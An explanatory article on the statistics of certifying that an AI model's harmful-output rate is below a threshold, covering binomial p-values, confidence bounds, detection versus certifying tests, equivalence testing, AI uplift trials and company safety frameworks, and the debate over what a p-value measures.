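# Can a p-value certify that an AI model's harmful-output rate is below a threshold?

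## What a test of the harmful-output rate calculates

Developers usually test a new AI model for harmful behaviour before they release it. In the simplest kind of test, they send the model many prompts and have people or software mark each output as harmful or harmless. This sample is small compared with the number of outputs the model will produce in use. A significance test lets the developer draw conclusions about all those outputs from the sample. It converts the count of harmful outputs into a number called the p-value. If the p-value is low enough, the developer may declare that the model's harmful-output rate is below some limit, such as 1 in 1,000.

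Even low rates matter when a model is used heavily. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that an AI model answering a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, would produce about one harmful output a day. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would produce about a thousand a day.

### Outputs, rates and thresholds

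An output is harmful if it meets a stated definition of harm, so the wording of the definition affects which outputs count. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines harm in 12 hazard categories for an industry benchmark of chatbots. Under its rules, a response may contain information about violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Medical advice without a disclaimer is a violation even if the advice is correct. The *judge* is whatever applies the definition, such as a person, a trained classifier, a language model or a list of banned words. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as a function that returns 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one.

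The *harmful-output rate* is the share of an AI model's outputs, over a stated population of uses, that meet the definition of harmful. The *population of uses* is everything the claim covers, such as all the English-language conversations that a bank's customers will have with its chatbot next year. The same model can have a very different rate over another population. The same prompt can also lead to different outputs, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. With one output per request, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful response. With 10,000 outputs per request, 74% led to at least one.

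Both of those percentages are shares of requests, whereas the harmful-output rate is a share of outputs. Published results do not always include enough detail to convert one into the other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's documentation of Claude 2, an older language model. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had led to a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Readers cannot tell from this how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

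The *threshold* is the harmful-output rate that the AI model has to be below. MLCommons, the non-profit behind AILuminate, gives its top grade only to systems with less than 0.1% violating responses, which it calls the "current ideal goal". The running example uses the same figure, 1 in 1,000.

### The test hypothesis and the p-value

The test starts from the assumption, called the *test hypothesis*, that the AI model's harmful-output rate is at or above the threshold. The developer then looks for results that would be improbable if this were true. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) set up the certification of language models this way in *Noisy but Valid*. They test *R* ≥ α against the alternative *R* < α, where *R* is the true failure rate and α is the threshold.

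A *certificate* is a declaration that an AI model's harmful-output rate is below the threshold, issued when the test rejects the hypothesis that the rate is at or above it. If the rate is at or above the threshold, the certificate is a *false certificate*, or type I error. A type II error occurs when the test fails to reject that hypothesis even though the rate is below the threshold, so the model doesn't get a certificate.

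Calculating how improbable a result is requires assumptions beyond the test hypothesis. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, use the term *statistical model* for the full set of assumptions behind such a calculation, including assumptions about how people collected the data and which results they chose to present. This is a mathematical model, separate from the AI model under test. Here it is called the *null model*, and it consists of the test hypothesis and *background assumptions*, such as the assumption that the judge makes no mistakes.

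The *p-value* is the probability, calculated under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a developer who wants to show a low rate, "extreme" means few harmful outputs. Statisticians disagree about whether a p-value measures the test hypothesis alone or the null model as a whole. The *significance level* is the cut-off for the p-value, here 0.05, and developers must choose it before the test.

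### Three thousand clean outputs

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 outputs and the judge finds none of them harmful. The test hypothesis allows any rate of 0.001 or higher, so the developer uses 0.001, the rate in that range that makes this result most probable. At that rate, each output has a 0.999 probability of being harmless.

If the outputs are independent, meaning that the label on one gives no information about the labels on the others, these probabilities multiply. (Prompts written from a shared template can break this assumption.) Two harmless outputs in a row have a probability of 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998. For a thousand in a row it is 0.37, and for all 3,000:

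*p* = 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0497

No result is more extreme than zero harmful outputs, so the p-value is the probability of that result under the test hypothesis. It is just under 0.05, so the developer can reject the test hypothesis and issue the certificate. Higher rates would make zero harmful outputs even less probable, with a probability of 0.0025 at a rate of 2 in 1,000.

The sample in this example is very close to the minimum, which is 2,995. The p-value is 0.05001 with 2,994 clean outputs and 0.04996 with 2,995. Kaur gets the same figure for keeping "false certification" below 5% at this rate. For a threshold of 1 in 100, a developer would need only 299 clean outputs. Many existing test suites are large enough for that threshold but too small for 1 in 1,000. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and an AI model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful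 outputs on it 12% of the time. For AdvBench, a widely cited suite of 520 prompts, the figure is 59%.

### One harmful output

If the judge finds *x* harmful outputs among *n*, the p-value is the probability of *x* or fewer. It comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of times an event occurs in *n* independent trials. Writing *r* for the threshold:

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *r*ᵏ (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, *x*

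Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* outputs are the harmful ones.

If one of the 3,000 outputs is harmful, the p-value is the sum of two probabilities. The probability of no harmful outputs is 0.0497, as before. The probability of exactly one is 3,000 × 0.001 × 0.999²⁹⁹⁹ = 0.149, where the factor of 3,000 appears because any of the outputs could be the harmful one. The p-value is therefore 0.199, which is too high to certify the model. A developer who wants to allow for one harmful output needs a sample of 4,742.

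| Harmful outputs found | p-value with 3,000 outputs | Fewest outputs for a p-value of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 0.423 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 0.647 | 7,752 |

The developer has to choose the larger sample size before testing starts. Suppose the developer finds one harmful output in 3,000, draws another 1,742 and issues the certificate if none of those are harmful. An AI model exactly at the threshold can then pass on either the first sample or the combined one, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

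Ghosh and colleagues base AILuminate's top grade on the raw share of violating responses, without a significance test. The official test has 12,000 prompts, so a system with 12 violating responses has a share of 0.1% and qualifies for the grade under their formula. By the binomial calculation, an AI model whose true rate on such prompts is 0.1% has about a 58% chance of producing 12 or fewer violating responses. A p-value below 0.05 would require six or fewer.

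### The upper bound and the rule of three

The same calculation can run in the other direction. Instead of fixing the rate at 0.001 and calculating a probability, the developer fixes the probability at 0.05 and solves for the rate. With no harmful outputs in 3,000, the equation is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.000998

or about 1 in 1,002. This is the exact 95% upper confidence bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. Any higher rate would give a p-value below 0.05, so the test rejects it. It follows that the bound lies below the threshold whenever the p-value lies below 0.05. Reporting the bound has the advantage that readers with a different threshold in mind can use it too.

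*RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on language models as graders, contains the general formula. For *x* harmful outputs among *n* (*x* < *n*) and a significance level α, the bound is the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*, which any spreadsheet can compute. One harmful output in 3,000 gives a bound of 0.00158, or about 1 in 633.

Nazeri and colleagues instead use a two-sided interval, which divides the 5% equally between a lower and an upper limit. With 3,000 clean outputs, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/3000) = 0.00123, which is above the threshold. A developer using this interval would need 3,688 clean outputs to bring the limit below it. Only the upper limit matters for a claim that the rate is below a threshold, and Greenland and colleagues consider a one-sided p-value appropriate when the hypothesis of interest is one-sided.

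When none of the *n* outputs is harmful, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. It comes from taking logarithms of (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = −2.996, and ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r* when *r* is small. For 3,000 outputs the rule gives 0.001, which equals the threshold, so a case this close needs the exact bound.

Medical researchers also use the rule. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit for that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that did not occur in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance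 prefers it to rates of spontaneous reports for assigning a frequency to side effects that surface only after a drug is on sale. As a result, a side effect that nobody saw in the trials can be listed as more common than it really is.

### What the 5% means

The significance level describes the procedure. If a developer applied the test to many AI models, each with a harmful-output rate of exactly 0.001, about 5 in 100 would pass, provided every background assumption held. AI models with higher rates would pass less often, so any AI model at or above the threshold would pass at most 5% of the time.

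The calculation assumes that the test hypothesis is true, so its result cannot also be the probability that the hypothesis is true. A result of 5% therefore does not mean that this particular AI model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, a reading that Greenland and colleagues list among the common misinterpretations of p-values. In the series just imagined, every AI model is at the threshold, so every certificate is false.

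The share of certificates that are false depends on which AI models are tested. Suppose 1,000 models are tested on 3,000 outputs each, and 900 of them have a harmful-output rate of 1 in 1,000 while the other 100 have a rate of 1 in 10,000. About 45 of the 900 and 74 of the 100 will pass, so 38% of the certificates will be false. If the two group sizes are swapped, fewer than 1% will be false, even though every certificate in both cases has the same p-value of 0.0497.

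Assigning a probability to one AI model's rate requires a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate before the test. The choice of prior has a large effect when the count is zero, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In one example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. A prior based on the old agent's known risk gives a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below 0.11%.

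Even priors meant to express ignorance can give different probabilities. For 3,000 clean outputs, a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a 5.0% probability that the rate is 0.001 or more. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.4%. The uniform prior's result is close to the p-value, but this doesn't justify equating the two, because that prior assigns a 50% probability to rates above 50%, which few people would believe of a commercial chatbot.

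### The background assumptions

The p-value of 0.0497, and with it the 5% limit on false certificates, rests on these background assumptions:

- The judge labels every harmful output as harmful and every harmless output as harmless.
- The judge applies the same definition of harm throughout the test.
- The test prompts are a random sample from the stated population of uses.
- The AI model in the test is the one that people will use, with the same instructions, settings and filters.
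- The AI model behaves in the test as it does in use.
- Each sampled output has the same probability of being harmful.
- The outputs are independent of one another.
- The developer chose the threshold, the significance level and the number of outputs before seeing any results.
- The developer counted every output in the sample, and would have reported the result whatever it was.

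## Finding no significant harm is different from showing that harm is rare

In the running example, the developer starts from the hypothesis that the AI model is unsafe and looks for evidence against it. This is a *certifying test*, because rejecting the hypothesis earns a certificate. Many reassuring results come instead from a *detection test*, in which researchers start from the hypothesis that the AI model is safe, and rejecting it means that they have detected harm. If they can't reject it, they report that they found no significant harm.

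### The same outputs under both tests

Suppose a developer samples only 100 outputs and runs a detection test of the hypothesis that the harmful-output rate is at most 0.001. In this test, an extreme result is a large number of harmful outputs. If the rate is exactly 0.001, the probability of at least one harmful output in 100 is 0.095, and the probability of at least two is 0.005. Zero or one harmful output is therefore not significant at the 0.05 level, so the AI model passes in either case.

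An AI model with a true harmful-output rate of 1%, ten times the threshold, has a 37% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 100 and a 37% chance of producing exactly one. Either result passes, so the model passes 74% of the time.

No AI model can pass the certifying test on 100 outputs, because even the best possible result, zero harmful outputs, gives a p-value of 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.90. The table compares the two tests at several sample sizes.

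| Outputs | Most harmful outputs that still pass the detection test | Chance of passing it at a rate of 2 in 1,000 | Chance of passing it at a rate of 1 in 100 | Smallest possible p-value in the certifying test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 98% | 74% | 0.90 |
| 300 | 1 | 88% | 20% | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 86% | 1% | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 61% | under 0.01% | 0.0497 |

Even with 3,000 outputs, an AI model whose harmful-output rate is twice the threshold is more likely than not to pass the detection test. If one to six of those outputs are harmful, the model passes the detection test but fails the certifying test.

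The 5% significance level also protects different people in the two tests. It limits how often a safe AI model fails a detection test, which mainly protects the developer, and how often an unsafe one passes a certifying test, which protects the public. A small sample makes a detection test easier for the developer to pass but a certifying test impossible.

Correcting for multiple detection tests can make passing easier still. Researchers often use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons to limit false positives. Suppose a developer tests 12 hazard categories with 100 outputs each. The corrected cut-off is 0.05/12 = 0.0042, and two harmful outputs in a category have a p-value of 0.0046, so they are no longer significant. A category with a true rate of 1% then passes 92% of the time. A developer who wants to certify that all 12 categories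 are below the threshold needs no correction, because a category at or above it has at most a 5% chance of passing its own certification test.

An AI model can easily fail the certifying test even if its harmful-output rate is below the threshold. A model with a rate of 1 in 2,000, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean outputs. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need to test about 19,400 outputs and could then accept up to 12 harmful ones.

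### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Medical statisticians met this problem when they wanted to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment works as well as the standard one. A non-significant difference doesn't show this, because a small enough trial will rarely find a significant difference even if one treatment is worse. Statisticians therefore reverse the hypothesis. In a *non-inferiority test*, researchers have to reject the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse than the standard one by at least some margin. In an *equivalence test*, they have to reject a difference of at least that size in either direction.

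*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, explains how to test for equivalence and non-inferiority. Before the experiment, researchers declare a margin, the largest difference they would still call "the same". Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides, they can claim equivalence. If it only stays above the lower limit, they can claim non-inferiority. The certifying test has the same structure as a non-inferiority test, but uses a fixed threshold instead of a comparison treatment.

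The standard equivalence test uses two one-sided tests (TOST). For a true difference Δ and a margin *m*, one tests the hypothesis Δ ≥ *m* and the other tests Δ ≤ −*m*, each at the 5% level. Rejecting both is the same as finding that a 90% confidence interval lies between −*m* and *m*, so the recipe's 95% interval is slightly stricter.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied this standard to claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Singh audited 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance, and five gave too little information for any numerical check. Singh concludes that the claims are unsupported by the evidence that came with them, not that they are false.

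These claims matter for safety because a developer may test one version of an AI model and release a compressed one. Two versions can score alike while behaving differently on individual prompts. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 percentage points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems, but from one version to the other, 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

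The sample size for an equivalence test depends on this rate of disagreement. Singh's formula is

*n* = (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β)² × *d* / *m*²

where *d* is the share of items on which the two versions disagree, α is the significance level and 1 − β is the intended chance of establishing equivalence. The *z* values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 and 0.842 for α = 0.05 and a chance of 80%. With 17.66% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, this gives 2,730 items. That is too few, because both one-sided tests have to reject. If the two versions are in truth equally accurate, 2,730 items give about a 60% chance of establishing it, and an 80% chance takes about 3,780. Under either calculation, halving the margin quadruples the number of items.

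*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses equivalence tests to check whether an AI model's scores on safety benchmarks change when the model runs inside a *scaffold*, software that lets it plan, use tools or divide up work. The researchers set the margin at 2 percentage points, the smallest difference they thought could affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence within that margin. The overall effect of one scaffold, ReAct, was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but also within the margin, so the researchers could report a real difference too small to affect that decision.

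A margin of 2 points suits benchmarks on which AI models score between 70% and 98%. It would be useless for the running example, because a harmful-output rate could rise from 0.1% to 2% and stay within the margin.

Researchers can also leave the choice of margin to the reader. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant, so it reports the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would succeed. For a harmful-output rate, researchers can report the upper confidence bound, which readers can compare with their own threshold.

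### Why high power does not rescue a non-significant result

Researchers sometimes defend a non-significant result by pointing to the *power* of the test, the probability that it rejects its hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. They argue that a powerful test would have found any harm that existed.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives an example in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, a blog post named after a 2012 paper by Sander Greenland. The hypothesis is that the mean of some quantity is at most 12. With 100 observations and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.2, and the test rejects the hypothesis when the sample mean exceeds 12.4. If the true mean is 12.6, the test rejects it 84% of the time, so the test has high power against 12.6. A sample mean of 12.35 is not significant, but it is closer to 12.6 than to 12,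 so it doesn't support 12 over 12.6.

Mayo accepts the example but argues that power analysis, correctly used, never justified that conclusion, only the claim that the mean is below 12.6. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, whose textbook popularized power analysis, also wrote that a non-significant result with high power shows an effect to be "no more than" a stated size. Mayo adds that this reasoning is a significance test with the hypothesis reversed. The reversed test rejects the hypothesis that the mean is at least 12.6 when the sample mean is below 12.4. Its risk of error is 16%, which is the detection test's chance of missing a true mean of 12.6.

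The same reasoning applies to the test with 100 outputs, which an AI model fails if it produces two or more harmful outputs. This test has 95% power against a rate of 4.7%, so a developer whose AI model passes can claim a rate below 4.7%, which is 47 times the threshold. If none of the 100 outputs was harmful, using the actual count instead of the pass mark lowers the upper bound to 3.0%. Mayo also recommends using the actual result, arguing that power is "too coarse" a measure.

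Greenland and colleagues would interpret results with confidence intervals and direct tests of alternative hypotheses instead of power. Researchers calculate power before a study, so it contains no information about how well the data fit any alternative. Mayo disagrees with Greenland and colleagues about how useful power is, but neither side treats a non-significant result as evidence that an effect is zero.

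### Reassuring conclusions from trials with people

Some of the best-known safety claims based on non-significant results come from *uplift trials*, which measure whether an AI model helps people do something dangerous. These trials compare two groups rather than estimate a harmful-output rate, but the direction of the test matters just as much.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the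 76 without (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, and the paper concludes that the AI models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures".

This was a detection test of the null hypothesis that AI models give no advantage. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Hong and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered.

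Whether the data support the words "not substantially" depends on how the increase is measured. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI models more than double a novice's chance of success. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval. If AI models have no effect, a trial would need about 365 people per group, by a standard approximation, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling from 6.6%.

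The result is more reassuring in percentage points. The upper limit of a 95% interval for the difference between the groups is about 7 points, while the forecasters had expected a difference of 15. If Hong and colleagues had declared a margin of 10 points in advance, they could have claimed non-inferiority, meaning here that AI models add less than 10 points. They declared no margin on either scale, so readers have to pick one after seeing the data.

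Other results point to some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI models, a large and significant effect.

One of the trial's senior authors discusses its use in policy in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, which is reasonable given how far it fell below the forecasts. But the post warns against basing a risk assessment only on such trials, since participants may be slow to learn how to get the most out of AI models. The models in this trial are also more than a year old.

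OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an earlier and smaller study, reached a similar conclusion. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading AI model at the time. With GPT-4, the experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher on a 10-point accuracy scale, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift".

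"At most" claims an upper limit, which the test didn't establish. OpenAI wrote that the sample was large enough to detect only very large effects. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested nothing else. It also noted that standard methods guard mainly against false alarms, while in tests of dangerous capabilities, missing a danger may be far worse.

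The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons without a prior hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. This is a good objection, and the footnote shows that the result depended on whether the correction was applied. Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against 1 of 25 without, but a difference at least that large in GPT-4's favour would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Marcus also notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin tosses all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent, as coin tosses would be.

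Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticised OpenAI's study and one by the research institute RAND Corporation that also found no significant difference. RAND's study had 15 teams of three people, and Walsh notes that with many more participants, the same differences in score could have been significant in either study. Two nonsignificant results are also no more reassuring than one. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10, so none is significant alone, but together they give a p-value of 0.01.

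OpenAI's assessment changed as its models improved. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk level for biology. OpenAI later gave that classification to ChatGPT Agent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. These systems were more capable than GPT-4, so the change doesn't show that the 2024 conclusion about GPT-4 was wrong.

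### Criteria in laws and company frameworks

No law or developer framework appears to prescribe a statistical test for a harmful-output rate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It defines catastrophic risk by the size of a possible incident (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), and that definition sets no maximum rate of harmful outputs for an AI model.

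Company frameworks mostly set thresholds for a model's abilities rather than for its rate of harmful outputs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies, which share *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which an AI model would pose severe risks and need new safeguards. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the updated frameworks of five leading developers "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

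xAI, which develops the Grok models, set the closest thing to a criterion for a harmful-output rate. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August, allowed the company to deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. The framework also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether AI models lie under pressure. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated both criteria in December.

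Neither document gives a number of queries, a significance level or a confidence bound, and the conclusion depends heavily on these. Suppose xAI puts 1,000 independent restricted queries to an AI model whose true answer rate is exactly 1 in 20. The model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 of them about 48% of the time. To certify at the 0.05 level that the rate is below 1 in 20, xAI would need to see at most 38 answers in the 1,000 queries. The smallest sample that could certify this is 59 queries, with none answered.

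The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls these thresholds "near-meaningless" and says that meeting them is little evidence of safety. It also points out that xAI did not say whether Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, had met the limit on restricted queries.

The framework's next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect in June and no longer includes the limit of 1 in 20. The company now promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size, and makes the final decision by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI can therefore consider evidence that a single rate leaves out, such as experts' attempts to get around the safeguards, but outsiders can no longer check a measured answer rate against a published limit.

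## What a p-value measures: one hypothesis or the whole statistical model

A developer who runs the certifying test on 3,000 outputs and finds none harmful gets a p-value of 0.0497, just low enough to reject the test hypothesis that the harmful-output rate is at or above 1 in 1,000. But the p-value also depends on every background assumption, including that the judge is accurate and the prompts are representative. Some statisticians therefore argue that a low p-value is evidence only against the test hypothesis and the assumptions taken together. Others hold that a test concerns one hypothesis, and that researchers should check the assumptions separately. The disagreement matters for certificates because a faulty test can give an unsafe AI model the same low p-value that a safe one would get.

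### The argument that a p-value concerns every assumption

Greenland and colleagues argue in four steps:

1. Researchers calculate the p-value as if every assumption in the statistical model were correct. The test hypothesis is only one of these assumptions.
2. A low p-value therefore means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions were correct together.
3. The p-value does not show which assumption is wrong.
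4. It therefore gives no specific information about the test hypothesis unless researchers can be sure of all the other assumptions.

The first step describes the calculation, and the second follows from it. The third is a point of logic. If several statements cannot all be true, at least one is false, but it could be any of them. In *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics*, Greenland and Rafi (2019) give the example of physicists who reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. The measurements did not fit the null model, which assumed that the equipment worked, and this turned out to be the false assumption.

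Stark (2016), in *The Value of p-Values*, objects even to separating the null hypothesis from the assumptions behind it, because he counts every assumption that goes into the calculation as part of the null hypothesis. In the running example, the developer can't calculate the probability of 3,000 clean outputs from a harmful-output rate of 0.001 alone. The developer must also assume, for example, that the outputs are independent and that the judge is accurate. A low p-value then means that either at least one of these assumptions, including the assumed rate, is wrong, or they are all right and something unlikely happened.

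Stark also warns against testing "straw man" explanations that could never have fit the data, because we learn nothing from rejecting them. A null model that includes a perfect judge is a straw man if we already know that the judge misses many harmful outputs.

A short calculation shows how little the labels reveal about which assumption is wrong. Let *r* be the harmful-output rate in real use. Let *t* be the rate on the test prompts divided by the rate in real use, so that *t* is below 1 if the prompts are too easy. Let *s* be the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches. If the outputs are independent and the judge never flags a harmless one, the probability that all *n* labels are "harmless" is

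(1 − *r* × *t* × *s*)ⁿ

Only the product of the three quantities matters, so very different situations can make the same result equally probable.

| Situation | Rate in real use (*r*) | Relative rate on test prompts (*t*) | Share of harm the judge catches (*s*) | Chance of 3,000 clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The null model is correct | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 5% |
| Harm is rare | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 74% |
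| The judge misses most harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 74% |
| The prompts are too easy | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 74% |

The last three situations all fit the data much better than the null model does, but certifying the AI model is justified only if harm is rare. A larger sample would not help to distinguish the three, because with 30,000 clean labels the probability would fall to 5% in all of them. The developer may have good reason to believe that the judge catches far more than 10% of harmful outputs, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than the 3,000 labels.

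An auditor can also swap the test hypothesis and a background assumption. Suppose the auditor knows from other work that an AI model's harmful-output rate is 1 in 1,000, and wants to test whether a judge detects harmful outputs reliably. If the judge labels 3,000 of the model's outputs and flags none, the p-value is again 0.0497, and the auditor can treat it as evidence that the judge misses harmful outputs.

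*Connecting Simple and Precise P-values to Complex and Ambiguous Realities* (Greenland, 2023) describes similar reasoning by the statistician R. A. Fisher about Gregor Mendel's pea experiments. Mendel's results matched his theory's predictions more closely than chance variation should allow. Fisher already suspected that someone had adjusted the data to fit the theory, and he took the close match as confirmation. Greenland notes that if there had been trusted records of how the data were collected, people could have taken the same result for a lucky accident.

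### Conditional and unconditional readings

Greenland and Rafi distinguish two ways to read a p-value. A *conditional* reading takes the background assumptions as given, so 0.0497 is evidence against the test hypothesis. An *unconditional* reading takes nothing as given, so 0.0497 describes how poorly the data fit the whole null model. The developer can then conclude only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a background assumption is false, or a 1-in-20 event has happened.

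Greenland compares the difference to reading a clock. "My clock says it's 4pm" is true even if the clock is wrong, while "it is 4pm" depends on the clock being right. People normally say "it is 4pm" and are normally right, because they have reason to trust their clocks. Greenland and Rafi likewise accept conditional readings where researchers control all the important conditions, as in many physics experiments, but they think health and social research rarely meets that standard.

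In a companion paper, *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, Rafi and Greenland (2020) suggest expressing p-values as coin tosses to show how much information they contain. The *S-value*, −log₂(*p*), is the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. For a p-value of 0.0497 it is 4.33, so the 3,000 clean outputs are only a little more surprising under the null model than four heads in a row. On the unconditional reading, this information counts against the null model as a whole, and the test cannot divide it among the assumptions about the harmful-output rate, the judge and the prompts.

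The unconditional reading is hard for a developer to use because a certificate is a decision. Greenland (2023) distinguishes two kinds of p-value in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*. A *divergence p-value* describes how far the data lie from what a statistical model predicts. A *decision p-value* is used in a rule with a known error rate, such as "reject if *p* is at most 0.05".

Divergence and decision p-values are often equal, which is why textbooks seldom distinguish them. For no harmful outputs in 3,000, both are 0.0497. For three, they differ. Three in 3,000 is exactly the rate the null model predicts at the threshold, so the data don't diverge from the model and Greenland's criteria require a divergence p-value of 1. The decision p-value, here the binomial p-value, is 0.647.

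The 5% limit on false certificates is an error rate, so the developer needs a decision p-value. Greenland points out that anyone who claims such an error rate assumes that the test hypothesis is the only part of the null model that could be false. Greenland and Rafi say that accepting or rejecting hypotheses at a cut-off depends entirely on this conditional reading. A developer who adopts the unconditional reading can still publish the p-value as a description of the data, but can't use it to issue a certificate. To certify the AI model, the developer has to give reasons for trusting the background assumptions.

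### Mayo and Cox: one hypothesis at a time

In the blog post *Is it impossible to commit Type I errors in statistical significance tests?*, Mayo (2020) argues that a significance test "only tests one null hypothesis at a time", and she rejects the idea that a p-value measures evidence against a whole statistical model. For example, a test of the mean of a normal distribution does not also test whether the distribution is normal, which researchers check with other tests.

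Mayo draws on the British statistician David Cox, who defined a significance test by a quantity that grows as the data become less consistent with the hypothesis "in the respect under study". Researchers must be able to calculate, at least approximately, the probability of a large value of this quantity if the hypothesis is true. On this definition, researchers use the background assumptions to calculate that probability, but they test only the hypothesis.

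Mayo's main example is the eclipse expeditions of 1919. Astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to see whether its gravity bends light as much as Einstein's theory predicts. Some of the photographs seemed to support Newton instead. By comparing them with the known positions of the stars, astronomers found that the sun's heat had distorted a telescope mirror, and they didn't have to assume anything about Einstein's theory to find this. In Mayo's terms, the test of the theory presupposed that the mirror was sound but did not test whether it was.

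Mayo adds that p-values do not "track" false assumptions, which can make a p-value too high as well as too low. This is a good reason not to treat a p-value as a general test for false assumptions. In the running example, a judge that wrongly flags harmless outputs raises the p-value, so a low p-value would never reveal that fault. Greenland accepts the general point, writing that any single summary of the data is sensitive to some faults but not to others.

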